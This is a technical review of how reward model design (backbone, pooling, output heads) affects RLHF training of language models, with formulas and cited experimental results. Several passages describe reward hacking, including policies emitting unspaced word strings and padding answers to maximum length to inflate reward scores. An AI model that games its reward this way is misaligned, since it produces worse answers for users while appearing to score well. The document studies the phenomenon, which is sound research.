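# Reward model architecture and its effect on RL fine-tuning of language models

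## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. In reinforcement learning, whatever selects actions is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each action is a whole answer.

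RLHF needs a reward model because people cannot judge answers fast enough to score every one produced in training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes a reproduction of an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. The reward model was trained on about 93,000 human comparisons, then scored a million summaries during reinforcement learning, none of which were rated by a person. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over into training, and the policy may learn to produce the answers that the reward model overrates.

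### The three stages

Most later work took its template from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT models. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but had not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the team's models wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair consisting of a preferred answer and a rejected one. The team trained the reward model on these pairs. In the last stage, policy optimisation, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000,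 which had no human labels, and was updated using the reward model's scores. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces how training recipes have grown from InstructGPT to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer directly, and developers now use such checks as the reward in much of their reinforcement learning. They still use learned reward models for qualities that no program can verify. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, combined both kinds of reward.

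### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair records which answer someone chose, with no number attached. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

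$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 means $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit the scores, training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

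The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when the order is reversed. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses. On pairs the model already ranks correctly, widening the gap still lowers the loss, but by less and less.

The formula doesn't fix the level of the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Developers usually choose a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt, a raw score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is not evidence that the first answer is better.

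In theory, the gap between two responses' rewards is the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 therefore predicts that people will prefer that response 73% of the time, though the actual rate may differ. When Huang and colleagues tested this on their reward models, larger gaps did go with more accurate rankings, but the predicted percentages did not match the observed ones well, perhaps because the test pairs came from a much wider mix of models than the training pairs.

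### From scores to a new policy

In each step of policy optimisation, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes answers that scored higher than expected more likely and the rest less likely. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score, as Lambert explains.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the eventual score from each point in the answer. It also clips each update to limit how far a single batch can shift the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value model. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of answers, but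 it subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping.

The choice of algorithm affects the reward model's design. PPO keeps four networks in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Ouyang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model's weights, so the reward model influenced training through both its scores and the value model. They gave this as a reason for using a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with their largest policy. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. RLOO and GRPO have no value model, so they don't have this constraint.

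Raising the score is only half of the objective. The standard form also charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned to score sensibly and helps preserve some variety in the answers. The penalty is largest for answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

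The objective has an exact solution, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed their own training method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the starting model times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

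For example, a prompt might have just two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model writes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight of A stays at 0.7, since $e^0$ is 1, and the weight of B becomes $0.3 \times e^2$, about 2.22. Dividing by the sum of the two weights gives B a probability of 0.76. If a different reward model scored A at 0 and B at 2, the weight of B would be $0.3 \times e^4$, about 16.4, and its probability would be 0.96.

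Both reward models rank B above A, so a test that looks only at rankings would rate them equally, but they lead to clearly different policies because the size of the gaps between scores also matters. If every gap doubles, doubling $\beta$ cancels the change exactly. But if a reward model stretches the gaps on coding prompts and squeezes them on medical ones, no single value of $\beta$ suits both. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall scale within each group, but the relative sizes of the gaps among three or more answers still matter. The spread of scores over the policy's likely answers, called reward variance, also affects how fast the policy learns.

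Real training runs move towards this optimum without reaching it. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. At that value, a reward difference of 1 between two answers would eventually multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A run of ordinary length is unlikely to produce the full shift, so when training stops can matter as much as $\beta$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty in their experiments acted much like stopping early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

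A language model can also be trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trained the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy therefore also serves as an implicit reward model. When Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data, the implicit reward model ranked new pairs less accurately than a separate one at all three sizes they tried.

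### What counts as architecture

In discussions of reward models, "architecture" usually covers five choices. InstructGPT's answers to them became the default.

| Design choice | What can vary | InstructGPT | Architecture in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | The type of pretrained network underneath | GPT-3, a decoder | Yes |
| Output | One score, several scores, a score for every token, or a written verdict | One score per answer | Yes |
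| Size | The number of parameters | 6 billion | Yes, as the depth and width of the network |
| Starting checkpoint | The weights with which reward model training begins | The supervised fine-tuned model | No |
| Number of models | One, or several in combination | One | Only of the system as a whole |

The backbone of a reward model is nearly always a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In a decoder, each token attends only to earlier tokens, which suits a model that writes text from left to right, while in an encoder each token attends to the tokens on both sides. Most reward models today use a decoder with, as Lambert describes, a small linear layer on top that turns the network's final state at the last token into a single number.

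Strictly speaking, an architecture is the layout of a network's computation: which layers it has, how wide they are, and what it outputs. A starting checkpoint is a set of values for the weights in that layout, so two reward models with the same architecture can start from different checkpoints. Combining several reward models does not change the individual networks. Researchers commonly treat the starting checkpoint and the combination of models as part of the architecture, because a developer has to make all five choices before training starts. This looser usage still excludes the preference data and the loss function.

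The five are hard to separate in practice. An encoder such as BERT differs from a modern chat model in how its tokens attend to one another, in size, and in pretraining text. Swapping one for the other changes all three, so such an experiment alone cannot show which difference caused the result.

### Measuring the reward model and the policy

The most common measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the reference labels. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% on pairs labeled by contractors whose other choices were in the training data and 69.6% on pairs labeled by contractors whose choices were not. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, and no architecture can come near 100% when people disagree this much.

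Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are tested. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one-billion-parameter reward models averaged 51% on one batch of test comparisons, about chance, and 77% on another. The pairs that matter most for training are presumably those the policy itself would produce, and accuracy on these (on-policy accuracy) may differ from accuracy on a public benchmark. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, so the two reward models in the example with answers A and B have the same accuracy.

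Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the answer that the reward model scores highest becomes the output. The resulting distribution of answers has a KL divergence from the starting policy of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain. Best-of-N picks among answers that the starting policy already writes occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting policy would almost never write, so a reward model that does well in best-of-N may still fail in reinforcement learning. However, when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the reward model's score, the two methods looked fairly similar. This gives some support for using best-of-N as a first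 test, since it takes little compute.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers. Huang and colleagues documented this in two runs with one-billion-parameter models, which reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At their setting of $\beta$, the KL penalty for the larger divergence was over 4 points of reward, but both runs still finished with a higher total reward, penalty included, than the healthy runs. Their summaries had turned into long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. Over-optimisation is the measurable pattern in which a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

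Catching this takes a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model. This report calls such a measure of the finished policy an alignment score. The most direct is a human win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the policy's answer to a baseline's. Win rates are expensive to collect, and they depend on the baseline and on the people judging. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, but on only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. About 40 contractors supplied most of the judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that their method aligned the model with the preferences of this group and of the researchers, not with human values in general.

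Experiments that need thousands of measurements often use a reference evaluator, a separate judge that stands in for true quality. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs for training smaller reward models, then scored the policies trained against those smaller models. They called its output the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same design with a 70-billion-parameter evaluator and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This design makes "true quality" exactly known and easy to measure, but only because the evaluator's scores are defined as true. The evaluator makes errors of its own, and if the smaller reward models share them, a policy can exploit those errors without any drop in the gold reward. Such an experiment therefore shows how a policy drifts from the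 evaluator, but not how far it would drift from human judgments.

Anthropic used a variant that starts from human data. According to Wang and colleagues, its researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high rewards. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss a bias present in all the comparisons, such as a general preference for long answers, because the bias would show up in both reward models.

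Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard replace the human judge with a language model, which compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. They are quick and easy to repeat, and most recent papers report them, but the judge's biases affect the results. The standard prompt for MT-Bench, an earlier benchmark of this kind, includes an instruction to disregard the order and length of the answers (reprinted by Lambert), which suggests that both had caused considerable trouble. Length also affected the results of Huang and colleagues. When they rescaled the rewards during training, the policy produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often.

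A judge of this kind can also favour one reward model over another for reasons unrelated to quality. In the same study, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 77% of pairs, while the smallest agreed on only about 40%. A policy trained against a reward model that already ranks answers as the judge does has an advantage with that judge, whether or not people would prefer its answers. The study also used larger policies with larger reward models, so the win rates don't separate the effects of the two.

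## Encoder and decoder backbones

A reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens. In a decoder backbone, each token's internal state can depend only on that token and earlier ones (causal attention), while in an encoder it can depend on the whole sequence (bidirectional attention).

For example, a prompt might ask for a cake recipe without nuts, and the answer might open with "Here is a nut-free cake" but list almond flour in its last line. In an encoder, the states for the opening sentence can depend on the last line. In a decoder, the states for the prompt and the opening sentence cannot depend on later text, so only the states from "almond" onwards can reflect the conflict. A decoder can still detect the mistake, because its final states can draw on the whole text.

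Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that causal attention makes reward models rely too heavily on the end of the text. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of chat answers, then hid increasing amounts of each test sequence, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed steady until about 80% of the text was hidden, then fell sharply. This may be weak evidence of a flaw, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so hiding the front of the sequence mostly removes text that could not have distinguished them. The paper also reports no such test on an encoder.

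Zang's test of a proposed remedy provides better evidence because it includes trained policies. The reward model was still a decoder, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but Zang added a term to its training loss. The term penalises differences between the top layer's attention, computed without the causal restriction, and the attention of a small DeBERTa encoder that reads both answers together. Once trained, the reward model runs as an ordinary decoder. Zang trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare their answers. Excluding ties, the policy trained against the modified reward model beat the one trained against a standard reward model in 61% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarisation. Without the part of the term that covers attention within a single prompt and answer, the win rates fell to 52% on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness. The encoder's attention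 patterns seem to carry something useful, but the experiment does not show whether an encoder would itself make a better reward model.

### Where the score comes from

A reward model's output layer usually turns one vector into one number, so the model must first reduce the states of several hundred tokens to a single vector, a step called pooling. In a decoder, the final token is the natural choice because only it can attend to the whole sequence. BERT and its relatives instead place a special CLS (classification) token at the start of the text. Bidirectional attention lets this token gather information from the whole sequence, whereas at the start of a decoder's input it could attend only to itself. Mean pooling averages the states of all the tokens and works with either backbone. An encoder trained to fill in masked words can also give the reward model's output as the word it predicts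 for a blank.

For decoders, most of the evidence favours the final token. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared four options on a reward model built from LLaMA, and the last token of the text gave the highest accuracy throughout. Taking the maximum of each dimension over all tokens did worst. The end-of-sequence marker, one position later, also did clearly worse than the last token. The paper's explanation is that the marker was absent from LLaMA's pretraining data, and that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few to teach the model to use it.

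*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) compared reward models that used the final token with ones that averaged over tokens, in best-of-N sampling from Llama 2. The final token did better on seven of eight safety measures. On one measure for Salad-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, the failure rate was 35% with no selection, 18% with the final token and 43% with averaging, so by this measure the averaging reward model picked worse answers than the policy gave unaided. There is still a case for combining several kinds of pooling, as *AdaJudge* (2026) does, on the grounds that the end of an answer matters most for reasoning while signs of good style are spread throughout.

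The strongest pretrained models are decoders, so some researchers have tried removing the causal restriction from an existing decoder. Two studies from late 2026 got opposite results when they tried this with decision models, which resemble reward models because they pick from a list of options in a single pass. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), bidirectional attention reduced the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 3.5 to 6.0 points on tasks like those in its training data and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on other tasks. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports improvements of up to 2.4 points at four of five model sizes, with repeat runs varying by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

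*StartLux-Decision* altered only 8 of 32 layers in its 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. The other study gave its Qwen3 model just two passes through the data to adapt, using a low-rank update, which trains far fewer numbers than the model contains. The result may depend on how much a pretrained decoder has to relearn, since it has learned everything under causal attention. In the Qwen3 model, pooling from the last token worked best under causal attention, and averaging over the question's tokens worked best under bidirectional attention.

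### Tiny Reward Models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) tests how well small encoders work as reward models. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder family from 2024, in versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters. ModernBERT was pretrained to fill in masked words, so Pan tried three formats for training it to predict preferences.

The conventional one pools the hidden states, through the CLS token or the mean, and adds a classifier on top. It gave disappointing results. Pan then labelled every token of a chosen answer as good and every token of a rejected answer as bad, hoping that the model would learn more from each example, but this did poorly too. The third format turned the comparison into a fill-in-the-blank question. The input opens with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", sets out the two answers as Choice 0 and Choice 1, and ends with "The better option is choice"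 and a masked word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(m \mid x, y_0, y_1)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two answers, and $m$ is the number of the better one. According to Pan, this format clearly beat the others, though the paper gives no scores for them.

Pan also limited the number of trainable parameters. Pan froze the lower layers to preserve the general knowledge of language gained in pretraining. For the reasoning model, Pan used DoRA, a low-rank method that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and adjusts the direction by adding the product of two thin matrices. At Pan's rank of 128, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix needs about 262,000 trainable parameters for its direction, compared with 1.05 million in full fine-tuning. DoRA did better than full fine-tuning on reasoning. Pan did not use it for the chat and safety models.

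An automated search chose the learning rate, the number of frozen layers, the DoRA rank and the wording of the instruction. The results suggest no general rule for how many layers to freeze, since the best chat model had 26 frozen layers at 400 million parameters and 2 at 150 million. Pan left testing each technique separately to later work.

Pan trained a specialist for each of three domains, plus one 400-million-parameter model on all the data. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of preference pairs, beside two existing reward models:

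| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ModernBERT specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three ModernBERT specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One ModernBERT model for all domains, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 SteerLM, a decoder, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa-v3, an older encoder, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

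On reasoning, a 400-million-parameter specialist slightly outscored a decoder 175 times its size. The overall score of 86.4 is an average across three separate models, and using them requires knowing which domain each prompt belongs to. RLHF prompts usually mix domains, so the single model's score of 75.6 is more relevant. That is lower than the score of the 150-million-parameter specialists. Pan also tried to make one good general model by averaging the specialists' weights, but this did not work.

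The older DeBERTa model is an encoder of about the same size, but it scored below chance on reasoning. It beat Pan's specialist on chat, although Pan later raised the specialist's score to 83.9 by first fine-tuning it on conversations. Bidirectional attention alone therefore does not determine how good a reward model is.

The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter decoder is also uneven, because Pan's models saw both answers at once, while the official test has a reward model score each answer separately. Pan acknowledges this and argues that real systems could also show the model both answers at once. Pan trained no policy against these models, so their effect on reinforcement learning is unknown.

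### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

PPO needs a number $r(x,y)$ for each answer that the policy samples. A standard reward model supplies one directly, because it scores each answer independently even when it trains on pairs, as *RLCD* (2023) explains. Pan's format takes two answers as input and produces only the probability that one is better than the other, so using it for reinforcement learning takes some work.

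One solution is to compare every sampled answer $y$ with a fixed anchor answer $a$ to the same prompt $x$. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that $y$ is preferred to $a$ equal $r(x,y) - r(x,a)$. The anchor's score $r(x,a)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO and RLOO compare the answers in a group with one another. The policy then receives the same signal as it would from ordinary scores.

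The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach, though with a large model that writes its verdict as text. The judge compared the policy's final answer with an anchor and chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the developers mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the developers kept the order of the answer and the anchor fixed for each prompt. Every answer in a group is then subject to the same bias, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. This works exactly only if the bias shifts every score by the same amount. If it pushes several answers to the top of the scale, the differences between their scores disappear.

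The developers had also tried using the judge's raw preference logits, which correspond to the log odds of each verdict. These gave nearly the maximum reward even when the policy's answer was barely better than the anchor or no better at all. Log odds therefore make a good reward only if the judge is well calibrated. A coarse five-level verdict worked better for Beam.

Another option is to compare the answers in a group with one another and use each answer's average win probability as its reward. A group of eight answers has 28 pairs, or 56 if each pair runs in both orders, whereas comparing each answer with an anchor takes eight comparisons. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) avoids the extra passes by placing all the answers in one sequence. A decoder processes the sequence once, and an output layer turns the state at each answer's last token into that answer's score. Under causal attention,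 an answer's score can depend on earlier answers but not later ones, so the order of the answers may matter.

### Policies trained against encoders

The closest thing to a matched test comes from a thesis on dialogue systems. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, trained a small GPT-2-based policy to help users find restaurants. It first learned from synthetic variations on five labelled dialogues, and then improved through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, on 45 unlabelled ones. The reward model classified each of the system's turns as appropriate or inappropriate, for a reward of +1 or −1. Zhang changed the reward model's backbone and kept its training data and procedure the same. The policy's final score is the average of two task-completion rates plus BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human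 replies:

| Reward model | Backbone | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 59.33 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 63.55 |
| BERT | Encoder | 64.80 |
| BERT-Large | Encoder | 66.09 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 67.73 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Encoder | 68.20 |
| GPT-2 with an added text-generation objective | Decoder | 70.35 |

Every encoder beat the plain GPT-2 reward model, which Zhang attributes to bidirectional attention. But BERT, which is about the same size as GPT-2, beat it by only 1.25 points, a difference of two of the 200 test dialogues on each of the two completion rates. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is 2.93 points, even though they have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in pretraining. Training the GPT-2 reward model to generate text as well as classify it added 6.8 points and put it ahead of every encoder. In this experiment, how the reward model was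 trained mattered more than whether its attention was bidirectional.

The policy was also tiny by current standards, and its task was narrow. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a modern chat model against encoder and decoder reward models matched in size, pretraining and preference data. Some later experiments used reward models built on Longformer, an encoder for long texts, but they were about the reward model's accuracy.

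In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters against both kinds of backbone, but the two reward models were not matched. One was PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter ModernBERT encoder, and the other was a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter policies almost equally, at 3.98 out of 5 with PrefBERT and 3.99 with the decoder.

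Human ratings, however, favored the PrefBERT policy. Four of the authors, who could not see which model had written which answer, gave it an average of 3.36 and the decoder's policy 2.55. The untrained Qwen model got 3.21, so by this measure training against the decoder had made the model worse. The decoder's policy wrote answers averaging 710 words, compared with 258 for the PrefBERT policy and 194 for the untrained model. By step 60 of training, its answers had reached the maximum length allowed, which suggests that it had learned to earn reward by writing longer answers.

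This result can't be credited to the encoder's attention, because the two reward models also differed in their training data and inputs. PrefBERT was trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, while the decoder was trained on 80,000 preference pairs. PrefBERT also compares each answer with a reference answer, which the decoder did not have, and this probably makes padding less likely to raise the score. The experiment does show that a 150-million-parameter encoder can train a useful policy when good reference answers exist. Policies trained with two older reference-based metrics, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, received much lower ratings from GPT-4.

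There is also some evidence from methods that choose among a policy's answers without training it. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model to choose among 30 answers from each of eight language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one 62% to 77% of the time, depending on the language model. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) studied how rating answers differs from ranking them, and its main finding held when RoBERTa-Large replaced a 7-billion-parameter decoder as the reward model for best-of-64 sampling. Small encoders can evidently pick out better answers from a policy's normal output, but neither study tested what happens when a policy trains against one and starts producing unusual text.

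### Costs and practical limits

Encoders are attractive mainly because they are small, though a decoder of the same size would save nearly as much memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-million-parameter model need 0.8 gigabytes, those of a 7-billion-parameter model need 14, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model need 140. Computation grows in about the same proportion, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The open reward models listed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) include a DeBERTa encoder with about 435 million parameters, GPT-2 decoders with about 774 million, and decoders with around 7 billion.

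Encoders and scalar decoders are also faster than models that write their verdicts, because both process the text in a single pass. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives rough figures of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised single-pass models and half a second to five seconds for language models that generate text. Pan regards the cost of a large reward model during RLHF as a one-time expense, and thinks the case for small ones is stronger in systems that score answers every time someone uses them.

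Causal attention requires less computation in some respects. A decoder's states for the prompt do not depend on the answer, so it can compute them once and reuse them for every answer in a GRPO group, while an encoder has to process the prompt again each time. PPO causes a bigger problem for encoders, because its value model must predict the eventual score at each point in an unfinished answer. A decoder can make all these predictions in one pass, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In an encoder, every token would also attend to the rest of the answer, so each prediction would need a separate pass over only the text up to that point. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the value model generally has the same architecture as the reward model. A developer who chooses an encoder for the reward model would probably need a decoder for the value model,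 and could not initialize it from the reward model's weights as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. GRPO and RLOO avoid this problem because they do not use a value model.

Context length is a harder limit for encoders. BERT and RoBERTa accept 512 tokens and ModernBERT accepts 8,192, and Pan's format must fit two answers within that limit. The GRPO experiments in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens and gave the reward models room for 25,000. An answer of 16,000 tokens would not fit in ModernBERT's context. ModernBERT might still score the final answer without the reasoning that led to it, since Beam's judge compared only final answers.

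Encoders also have their own tokenizers, which split text into numbered tokens. The token numbers that a Llama or Qwen policy outputs don't match ModernBERT's, so the training code has to turn each answer back into text, replace the policy's formatting markers with those the reward model expects, and tokenize it again. A mistake in any of these steps may produce plausible but wrong scores without raising an error. If the reward model scores every token, the code must also map those scores to the policy's tokens, which split the text differently.

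*RewardBench 2* (2025) restricted its PPO experiments to reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, to avoid the complication of differing tokenizers. Even among those, policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. An encoder reward model for a chat policy always comes from a different base model. Qwen policies still improved under PrefBERT, which suggests that the mismatch need not prevent improvement, at least when the reward model has a reference answer.

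## Output layers: one score, several scores, or a score for every token

As Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, describe, the linear layer at the top of a scalar reward model replaces the language model's unembedding layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If $z$ is the backbone's state at the last token, a list of $d$ numbers, and $w$ is a list of $d$ learned weights, the reward is

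$$r(x,y) = w^\top z = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i$$

In the smallest reward model that Lochab and Zhang used, $d$ is 512. Removing the unembedding layer cut the network from 70 million parameters to 44 million, and the layer that replaces it has only 512 weights.

The policy receives only the sum, so three kinds of information are lost. A helpful but risky answer and a dull but safe one can both score 1. A familiar kind of answer and one unlike anything in the training data can also both score 1, though the second score is little more than a guess. And if a long solution scores badly because of one wrong step, the score does not show which step it was. Researchers have designed output layers, or new ways of training the usual one, to recover each kind of information.

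### Separate scores for separate qualities

A multi-output reward model has several small output networks, called heads, on one backbone, each trained to score a different quality. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the scores have to be combined, most simply with a weighted sum. But fixed weights suit some prompts better than others. Suppose that, for a prompt asking for something dangerous, an answer that complies scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while a well-explained refusal scores 0 and 2. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the dangerous answer gets the higher total, 0.8 to 0.6. Swapping the weights gives the refusal the higher total, 1.4 to −0.8.

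Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, trained a reward model to vary the weights with the prompt. GPT-4o rated each answer in their training data for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2. It also chose one of five weightings, from helpfulness alone for harmless prompts to harmlessness alone for extremely dangerous ones. The team then built three reward models on the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text:

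- The single design has one head, trained directly on the weighted score.
- The sequential design first trains a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head. It then freezes them and the backbone, and trains a small network to turn their two scores into a final one.
- The parallel design trains three heads at once, for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score.

The parallel design minimises

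$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_w(x,y_c) - r_w(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{r}(x,y) - \mathbf{s}\rVert^2\big]$$

where $r_w$ is the weighted score, $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of all three scores and $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of their labels. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second pulls each score towards its label. Only $r_w$ goes to the policy, so the other two heads affect the policy only through what they teach the shared backbone.

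On held-out pairs whose labels differed by at least 2 points, the single design ranked 79.1% correctly by weighted score, the sequential design 85.5% and the parallel design 96.3%. Wen and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO. The table shows, as percentages, win rates against the untrained model on two benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded on MM-SafetyBench, and the share of safe answers on SIUO. SIUO tests images and questions that look harmless separately but become dangerous in combination.

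| Reward model's output | BeaverTails-V, helpful | BeaverTails-V, harmless | SPA-VL, helpful | SPA-VL, harmless | Attacks that succeed (lower is better) | SIUO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| Single | 13.9 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 37.3 | 41.9 |
| Sequential | 51.4 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 39.2 |
| Parallel, full method | 62.7 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 31.7 | 63.5 |
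| Parallel, without preparatory training | 58.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 53.0 | 38.8 | 59.9 |

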